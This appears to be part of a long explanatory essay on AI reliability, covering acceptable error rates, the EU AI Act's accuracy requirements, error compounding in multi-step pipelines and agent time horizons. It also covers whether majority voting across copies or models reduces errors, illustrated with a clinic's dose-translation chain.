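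Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testing alone cannot justify a claim as strong as one failure in a billion (a later section covers how much testing such claims need). Engineers therefore also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which they can't get for a machine learning model that learned its behaviour from examples. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting little trust in the model and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can fully analyse. The ceiling then applies to the system as a whole. For the clinic, this could mean a short program that blocks any dose not on an approved list, although such a list would have allowed the 50 milligrams.

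Nobody can trade away a ceiling on the error rate for convenience, but a ceiling ignores what happens to people who go without the system. If the clinic's only alternative to an occasionally wrong note were to give patients no instructions at all, a limit of one error in a million might leave them worse off.

### What the law requires

Legislators could set a maximum error rate by law, but the European Union mostly hasn't done so for AI. Its AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors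 and faults, for example through backups.

Article 15 contains no maximum error rate. It would be hard to write one that suited both a credit score and a medical scan, and a single figure would again ignore how serious each error is. In practice the provider decides first. Article 9 requires it to test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. This at least prevents the provider from choosing a threshold that its test results already meet. Regulators can disagree with the choice later, and courts may eventually decide what "appropriate" means.

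Technical standards are supposed to make the word more precise. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The committees that write these standards therefore have considerable influence over what level of accuracy is acceptable, though few of the people affected will have heard of them.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready. Even then, Article 15 will cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. The clinic's chain might fall outside that class if it doesn't count as a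 medical device, although a wrong dose would be just as dangerous to the patient.

The accuracy declaration may be the most useful part of Article 15, because buyers could compare the stated figure with the accuracy they need. But the figure will help them only if the provider also defines what counts as an error and describes the test conditions.

### Do people ask more of machines?

All four standards leave room for judgement, and some evidence suggests that people judge machines more harshly than they judge people. A radiology department in Copenhagen had spent almost a year preparing to use an algorithm that looks for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. The algorithm was wrong about the first patient. The team's own scepticism after this surprised them, and they decided to ask colleagues how many mistakes would be acceptable.

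In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report that staff at a morning conference would accept errors in an average of 11.3 per cent of knee reports from people, but only 6.8 per cent from AI. Earlier research had found that human readers disagreed with experts in 10 to 14 per cent of cases, and that this algorithm was wrong in 13 per cent. Both error rates were close to the staff's limit for people and well above their limit for AI. If the department had enforced these limits, it would have rejected an algorithm that made about as many errors as the people who would go on doing the work.

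The poll is fairly weak evidence. It covered 44 people, including secretaries, and everyone answered the question about humans first. Individual answers varied far more than the averages did. The researchers also excluded one person who would have accepted error rates of 30 per cent from humans and 80 per cent from AI. Including that answer would raise the averages to about 11.7 per cent for humans and 8.4 per cent for AI, and shrink the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3.

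In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64 per cent of respondents wanted AI to outperform the average specialist if it was screening for disease, and 80 per cent wanted this if it was helping a specialist make a diagnosis. Perhaps more of them wanted it in the second case, even though a specialist would still be in charge, because they thought a specialist has no use for advice worse than her own opinion. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants found it much easier to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they expected people to make mistakes and technology to work.

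The exception is a study of patients with macular disease, which damages central vision. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* describes how participants ranked combinations of features, which made them weigh having a human decision-maker against other things they wanted. They cared most about the error rate and about having the result checked. Whether a human or an AI system made the decision had only a minor effect, and which of them checked it made almost no difference. Some participants had nevertheless written comments saying that AI should not be used at all. People may object to machine errors in principle and still choose the more accurate option when they have to give something up for it.

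The error rate people say they will tolerate can also be a poor guide to what they accept in daily use. Before an English hospital project introduced software to prioritise chest X-rays, staff expected it to raise too many false alarms but thought they would tolerate some. Afterwards, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, few of them found the number acceptable.

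There are good reasons to be stricter with machines. Two of the Swedish women pointed out that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while a fault in a program could repeat the same mistake everywhere. The errors could also all fall on one group, as with the obstacle detector and wheelchair users. Lenskjold and colleagues add that most approved medical algorithms are "locked", so they keep giving the same wrong answers over time. A new program's error rate is less certain than that of a profession with decades of results. A developer who measured 7 per cent in a trial might see 12 per cent at another hospital, and a stricter limit leaves a margin for that.

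The main argument against the double standard is that it can leave patients with more errors. If human readers are wrong in 13 per cent of cases and an algorithm in 10 per cent, a department that insists on 6.8 per cent from the algorithm will keep the human readers and accept 30 extra errors per 1,000 patients. Those patients are no better off because a person made the error. Some departments are also short of radiologists, so patients may face a long wait without the algorithm. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate, provided it maintains reasonable standards and helps departments that lack staff.

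The case for strictness seems strongest when a system is new, and when its errors are likely to be concentrated in one group or repeated at many sites. Those are reasons to demand a safety margin and look closely at who is affected, but they weaken as evidence accumulates and don't justify a permanent rule that machines must make fewer errors than people in every job. The Copenhagen department had a sensible way to collect that evidence, because a specialist later read every X-ray the algorithm had sorted. Over time, the department could learn from those readings which patients the algorithm got wrong, which can't be determined from its 13 per cent error rate alone.

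## What happens to errors when components work in sequence?

Each of the clinic's three components can pass its own test while the finished notes miss the clinic's target. Suppose the clinic tests the components separately, always with correct inputs. The recogniser gets 98 per cent of instructions right, the language model 97 per cent and the translator 95 per cent. If a mistake at any step spoils the note, the share of correct notes is the product of the three figures:

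0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.903

About 97 notes in 1,000 are wrong, although no component is wrong more than 50 times in 1,000. Adding the error rates gives nearly the same answer when they are few and small (2 + 3 + 5 = 10 per cent).

### Steps without repair

The multiplication assumes that any single error spoils the result and that no later step repairs it. It also assumes that the errors are independent, so an instruction the recogniser gets right is no easier or harder than average for the language model to summarise.

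With three components, the assumption that errors are independent hardly matters. If the errors never fell on the same notes, 90 per cent of the notes would be correct, and if they overlapped as much as possible, 95 per cent would be. The assumption matters much more over 100 steps. With a 1 per cent error rate at each step, independent errors would leave 37 per cent of results correct, compared with none if the errors never overlapped and 99 per cent if they overlapped completely.

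Real errors overlap. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which several agents built on the same language model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gave the wrong answer. In a chain where every step must succeed, multiplying underestimates the chain's reliability when failures overlap this way, because they are concentrated in fewer runs.

Still, independence is a useful starting point, and it shows how demanding long chains are.

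| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | about 6,931 steps |

A system that must succeed 90 per cent of the time over 100 steps therefore needs about 99.9 per cent success at each one. The last column comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

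number of steps = ln(required success rate) ÷ ln(success rate per step)

An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy per step looks tiny on a test of single steps, but by the same formula it allows a chain ten times as long with the same overall success rate. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, point out that a system with a 1 per cent error rate per step should fail after about 100 steps. Their system completed more than a million by taking a vote among several outputs at each step, a method the next section explains.

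### When later steps repair errors

Many chains can recover from a mistake. A coding assistant may write a faulty line, run the program, see it crash and correct the line. A simple model of this uses two probabilities: the chance that a step introduces an error into correct work, and the chance that a step repairs incorrect work.

Suppose these chances are 2 and 20 per cent. After each step, the share of wrong work is:

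new error rate = 0.80 × old error rate + 0.02 × (1 − old error rate)

The first term is the wrong work that the step failed to repair, and the second is the correct work that it spoiled. The error rate stops rising when each step repairs as much work as it spoils, which happens at an error rate of 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.20), or about 9 per cent.

| Steps completed | Error rate with repair | Error rate without repair |
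|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 8% | 18% |
| 50 | 9% | 64% |
| 100 | 9% | 87% |

The long-run level of errors depends only on the ratio between the rate of new errors and the repair rate. Halving the rate of new errors to 1 per cent or doubling the repair rate to 40 per cent would bring the level down to just under 5 per cent, so a developer can choose whichever is cheaper.

This model also makes strong assumptions, namely that work is either right or wrong, that both chances stay constant, and that every error is equally easy to repair. In practice, the remaining errors are probably the difficult ones, because the easy ones are repaired first. The 9 per cent is the share of work that is wrong at a given moment. By step 50, about 64 per cent of runs will have contained an error at some point. If the system sent an email or paid a bill while the error was there, a later repair comes too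 late to prevent that.

To correct an earlier error, a later component also needs the information that reveals it. The clinic's language model could have flagged the mismatch between the dose and the tablet count. But it left the count out of its summary, and after that even a perfect translator could not have recovered the right dose.

Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result showing that if no new information enters a chain of agents from outside, one ideal decision-maker with all the original information can do at least as well as the chain. Extra steps help when they bring in new information, such as a crash report, the original recording or an outside check on the dose (a later section covers such checks).

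### Chains and single models in speech translation

Speech translation is a practical test because engineers have built it both as a sequence of components and as a single model. The older design passes a speech recogniser's transcript to a translator, while the newer one turns recorded speech directly into text in the other language.

At IWSLT, an annual conference on spoken-language translation, systems that transcribe speech and then translate the transcript have competed against single models that translate speech directly. The single models started well behind and had nearly closed the gap by about 2020, but the chained systems went on winning many of the comparisons for several years afterwards. They did so even though multiplying the accuracies of the steps seems to favour the single model, which has no transcript to get wrong. A single model can also use information that a transcript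 leaves out, such as the rise in a speaker's voice that turns a statement into a question.

One reason to use separate components is that developers can train a recogniser on plentiful transcribed speech and a translator on plentiful translated text, whereas recordings paired with translations are much scarcer. A single model avoids errors at the hand-off, but it may do the whole job less well than two specialised models do their parts. To improve on the clinic's chain, a model that turned the doctor's speech directly into a Spanish note would have to get more than 90.3 per cent of notes right.

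A translation system can also repair some errors in the transcripts it receives. Developers can train it on transcripts with missing punctuation and typical recognition errors so that it learns to translate them sensibly. This is a small-scale example of the introduce-and-repair model. It works when the error can be detected from the surrounding words, so it would not have helped with a wrong but plausible dose.

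The doctor can read the English transcript and correct it before anyone translates it. Even if switching to a single model made the notes slightly more accurate, the clinic would lose this check because the doctor would see only the Spanish.

### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

In the calculations so far, the chance of a new error stays the same however long the chain runs. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this holds for a language model, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

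All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant success rate would have to be about 95.5 per cent per turn to match that, which is lower than the near-perfect rate on the first turn. The models therefore became less accurate as the turns went on. A wrong total carried over from an earlier turn can't explain this, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had reached.

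The decline could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct record, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length explained some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, but they also did worse when the record contained errors.

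Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from how developers train language models. A model learns to produce a likely continuation of the text so far, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is fairly likely. In the introduce-and-repair model, self-conditioning would raise the chance of a new error after the first few. If that chance rose from 2 to 10 per cent while the repair rate stayed at 20 per cent, the long-run error rate would rise from 9 to 33 per cent.

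Asking ordinary models to write out their working did not remove the effect. It disappeared only in the reasoning models the researchers tested, which developers train to generate working before they answer. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that training these models by rewarding correct answers may make them less likely to continue a pattern. It may also matter that the software removes the working from earlier turns, and that the models' new working did not refer back to their earlier answers.

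Deleting older turns also helped the other models. This works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but it would be risky in a task that depends on an instruction given at the start. Telling models to check their previous answers helped less. Some improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

The researchers also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in one go with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. At a constant error rate, that would mean about one mistake in 9,750 additions for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how much models can differ on a task with trivial steps.

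Adding numbers is very different from most real work, so Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three tests where agents search for information, shop online or move around a simulated house. They judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. In one failed run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgements are subjective, and an agent may repeat a bad search only because it can't produce a better one. The controlled addition experiment is much stronger evidence that earlier mistakes can cause later ones, at least in models without that training.

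The clinic can easily avoid most of this problem by starting a fresh session for each patient, so a mistake in the first note of the morning can't affect later notes.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Agents that write software or analyse data don't work in countable steps, so researchers measure the length of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does this for more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is the time a human expert would need, and the agent usually finishes much sooner.

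In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that METR's results follow from a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. The 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and 12.5 per cent of three-hour tasks. This is the multiplication rule with minutes in place of steps. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

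If the failure rate is constant, as the theory assumes, a model's 80 per cent horizon should be 32 per cent as long as its 50 per cent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been about 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data, but warned that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of task.

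The people in METR's data fit a constant failure rate less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts roughly 6 per cent success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was over 20 per cent. People may be better at repairing their own mistakes, or the curve may mix experts with weaker performers, with the experts producing most of the successes on long tasks.

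Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number, k, to describe how the failure rate changes:

chance of success = exp(−(task length ÷ scale)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The value of k was around 0.6 for every agent and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

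### The gap between 50 and 80 per cent

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026 with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts the model's 80 per cent horizon at a little over three hours. An employer who could accept failure half the time might give the model tasks that take a person two days, but one who needed it to succeed four times out of five could give it only tasks that take a morning.

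If we assume the 50 per cent horizon is exactly 16 hours, we can calculate what different curves imply for higher success rates. METR's curve is log-logistic, which means it is S-shaped when task length is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The last row uses the version of this curve that passes through both reported horizons.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
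| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |
| Log-logistic through 16 and 3 hours | 3 hours | just under 4 minutes |

The constant-rate model clearly overestimates the time horizon at 80 per cent success. At 99 per cent, the standard many businesses would want, the estimates range from under a minute to nearly 15 minutes. Ord reports that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, and calls 99 per cent horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

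An 80 per cent horizon shorter than the constant rate predicts could mean that agents become more reliable as they work, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 1 per cent chance of failure at each step and the other half carry a 20 per cent chance. The average failure rate on the first step is 10.5 per cent. After ten steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, and nearly nine in ten of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. The average failure rate on the next step is about 3 per cent, although the chance of failure on each kind of task has not changed.

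METR's results suggest that tasks do differ this much. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every task, all six runs would agree on only about 3 per cent of tasks. A 50 per cent horizon therefore describes a collection of tasks better than any single task. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always failed could keep those for people.

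*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's cannot establish how the failure rate changes during a task. When the 80 per cent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, as it is for Claude Mythos Preview, the curve is compatible with a rate that falls, stays constant or rises. Running the same task repeatedly can help to distinguish these possibilities. If the rate is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are exactly as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises, success on the two-hour task is less likely than two successes in a row on the one-hour task.

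Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data sets, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer data set, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

These results need caution, partly because Zhao is the sole author and discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though he checked the proofs and results himself. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. METR never measured the same task at two lengths, so an apparent rise could mean that longer tasks are harder for agents in ways that human time doesn't measure. The mathematical point about the curve is stronger than the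 finding about the models, and it undermines Ord's first two conclusions. Nobody yet has good evidence that agents become safer to leave alone after a good start.

The horizons have grown since May. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update puts the horizons of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week of a person's time, but that the models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such figures overstate what agents can do in real jobs. In its analysis of OpenAI's internal data, the 80 per cent horizon on the company's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The essay attributes this gap to the choice of test tasks, which favours work that a program can mark as right or wrong.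 An agent on such a task can often run a test and fix its mistake, but the clinic's translator has no test it can run to check a dose.

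## When do more copies or more models make the answer more reliable?

Without a test for a wrong dose, the clinic could still run the same step several times, or run several different programs, and keep the majority answer. The extra computing costs little compared with a doctor's time. Whether taking the majority answer makes the notes safer depends mainly on whether the programs make mistakes on the same notes.

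### Juries and unreliable parts

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied juries that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) restates his theorem: if jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, a larger jury is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. If each juror is instead wrong more often than not, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

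John von Neumann applied majority voting to machines in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He wanted to know how a computer could work reliably when any of its parts might fail at any moment. One of his designs uses three copies of each part and feeds their outputs to a device that reports the majority.

Suppose three components each give a wrong yes-or-no answer 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

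3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent. Von Neumann assumed that the voting devices fail too. If the device reports the opposite of the majority 1 per cent of the time, the error rate rises to 3.7 per cent, and adding components cannot bring it below 1 per cent.

Now suppose that all three components fail together on 6 per cent of inputs, perhaps because those recordings are noisy, and err independently on the rest. If each is still wrong on 10 per cent of all inputs, it must be wrong on 4 of the remaining 94 per cent, which is about 4.3 per cent of them. The majority's error rate is then:

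0.06 + 0.94 × (3 × 0.043² × 0.957 + 0.043³) = 0.065

| Components voting | Error rate if errors are independent | Error rate if all fail together on 6% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 6.0% |

Nine components that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time can give a combined result that is either a hundred times better than a single component's or less than twice as good. An engineer who tested the components one at a time would measure 10 per cent in both cases and couldn't tell which system she had.

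### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

It is often reasonable to assume that identical hardware parts fail independently, because they wear out at different times, but every copy of a program has the same design mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* makes this distinction and argues that redundancy improves software only to the extent that design faults cause independent failures.

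Engineers hoped to avoid the problem by having separate people write separate programs for the same job and taking the majority output. This is called N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million more.

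Six of the versions never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, at least two versions failed together, and on two inputs eight did. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the researchers' conclusion that a model that assumes independent failures "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

Voting among three versions would still have cut failures 19-fold. The average version failed about 700 times in a million tests. The published counts of joint failures imply that the majority in an average group of three would have been wrong about 37 times. If the versions had failed independently, it would have been wrong fewer than two times.

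In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) looked for the reasons separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Some programmers had made equivalent logical mistakes, apparently because parts of the problem were harder than others. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Keeping the programmers apart could not prevent either, because they all had to solve the same problem.

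Supporters of N-version programming objected to, among other things, the experiment's use of students and the way the versions had been developed and tested. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* said that critics had misdescribed both the work and its claims. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that independence failed for this particular program, and had urged caution. That limited conclusion holds up well. Professional programmers might have shared fewer mistakes, but anyone who multiplies failure rates together needs evidence that the failures are independent, and the experiment showed that writing the versions separately isn't enough to establish this.

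For the most dangerous uses, it may be impossible to get evidence that the copies or models fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software needs.

N-version programming was also expensive, since N programs cost roughly N times as much as one. Language models have changed that, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. But if one model writes all of them, they are less independent than the students' programs were, because they effectively share an author.

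### A million steps without an error

The best evidence for voting among language models is the million-step result from Meyerson and colleagues. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving the puzzle with twenty disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Language models that try to write out the whole solution can usually solve it with up to five or six disks, but fail almost every time with more.

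The researchers made a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, for each move. The prompt gave the positions of the disks, the previous move and a written strategy, and the model had to return the next move and the new positions. The prompt left out the rest of the history, so an earlier confused answer could not influence the model.

At every step, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p and the only competition is one wrong answer, the right answer wins with this probability:

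1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

Here k is the required lead. For a model that gets 99.9 per cent of single moves right, the formula gives these results:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A lead of four votes would be enough for about a billion steps. The number of calls needed per step therefore grows slowly as the task gets longer, provided the system votes on every small step. If each call had to make many moves, two calls would rarely produce the same sequence, and the system would need an enormous number of calls to find a winner.

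The formula assumes that errors on separate calls are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. The model was so accurate that each run can have contained only a few dozen errors, so the check rules out a large overlap between the two sets of errors but not a small one.

In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong on a small number of steps, but more often than chance would explain. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of space. To reduce the number of double errors, the system discarded any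 answer that reached 750 tokens or broke the required format. Few answers were that long, so this barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases where two answers were wrong on the same step.

One step still needed 18 votes. The model gave two wrong answers, which differed only in where disk 13 ended up in the stack. In samples of both, it had mistaken the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and tried to move disk 13. The right answer won the vote, but the researchers don't know why this step was so much harder than the others.

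The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Each move has exactly one right answer under the given strategy, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches. The steps are all about equally hard, and everything the model needs for each one fits in a few lines of text. The researchers also knew every correct move in advance, so they could measure the error rate and choose the required vote lead before they paid for the full run. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle perfectly, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a plan it was given.

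Work has begun on tasks that the system must split up for itself. Another version of the system got every problem right when multiplying two five-digit numbers, and 95 per cent right with two six-digit numbers. These problems also have a single answer that a program can match exactly. But two good Spanish translations of a clinic note may share hardly a sentence, so someone would have to decide which differences count as disagreement before a program could compare them.

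### How often language models share mistakes

Different models should make less similar errors than repeated calls to one model, but their errors still overlap more than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

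Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The random baseline is rather low, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern, because good models would agree on the right answer and the leaderboard would mark them all wrong. That can't explain a third set of results, in which 20 models rated how well people's CVs fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from the researchers' own ratings were also strongly correlated, especially among the more accurate models.

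Shared errors can leave a suitable applicant with no interviews. In a simulation using the CVs, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, but when one model underrates an applicant, the next employer's model may make the same mistake.

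Kohli calculated what such overlap does to a vote. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. For each pair of models, Kohli measured the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

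9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

As the panel grows, the number of independent models it is equivalent to approaches 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, so even a hundred models like these would be worth fewer than three independent ones. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the correlation and made the nine votes equivalent to only 1.94 independent ones. Two models from the same company were only slightly more alike than two from different companies.

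The formula describes how precisely an average can be estimated from correlated answers, so "two votes" is only a rough guide to how accurate a majority will be. Kohli also estimated that nine independent models would have reached about 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent for the real panel. This probably overstates the gap, because the estimate accounts for hard items by sorting them by how much people disagreed about them, and those may not be the items models get wrong.

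Comparing the vote with the best single model avoids both problems. The last row of this table comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Models voting | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
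| Relation between two sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The 15 models averaged only about 75 per cent on the law questions, and the vote beat 11 of them. Someone who couldn't tell which model was best would have done better to take the vote than to pick a model at random, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. But a few hundred questions with known answers were enough to identify the best model, and using it alone takes a fifteenth as many calls.

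The vote lost for two reasons. It counted the weakest models, which scored under 60 per cent, equally with the strongest. Also, when models got a question wrong, on average 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong option. That figure may be slightly too high, because a question that only one model gets wrong counts as full agreement. Giving more accurate models more weight hardly helped in Kohli's tests, raising the score of the first vote in the table from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent.

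At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the law questions. Each question had four options, so if all 15 models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7 per cent of them (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The figure is therefore no evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the models collectively know the answers and voting fails to extract them.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that in their model of correlated errors, even the best possible way of combining answers leaves some error, however many components take part. Replacing a crude vote with a better method therefore would not remove the limit. If each component has a 10 per cent error rate and the correlation in their model's hidden measure of difficulty is 0.5, the combined error rate cannot fall below about 3.5 per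 cent. They also prove that if errors were independent, the best group of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors overlap, a weaker model that makes different mistakes can be more useful than another strong one.

### Do different random seeds give independent errors?

Calling the same model again is easier than finding one that makes different mistakes. A language model picks each word partly at random, and changing the random seed, the number that starts this process, can change the answer. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) assume that errors from calls with different seeds are statistically independent. They claim that, under this assumption, 13 calls, each with a 5 per cent error rate, can together reach 3.4 errors per million, the target of the Six Sigma method in manufacturing.

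A new seed changes which of the model's likely answers comes out, but not what the model has learned or been asked. If a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time on average, voting removes nearly all the errors when every question carries that same risk, but none when the model always fails on one question in 20 and never on the others. On a question the model usually gets wrong, voting makes an error more likely. If a recogniser wrongly transcribed the dose in the doctor's recording as "fifty" in 80 per cent of attempts, a majority vote of three attempts would be wrong about 90 per cent of the time.

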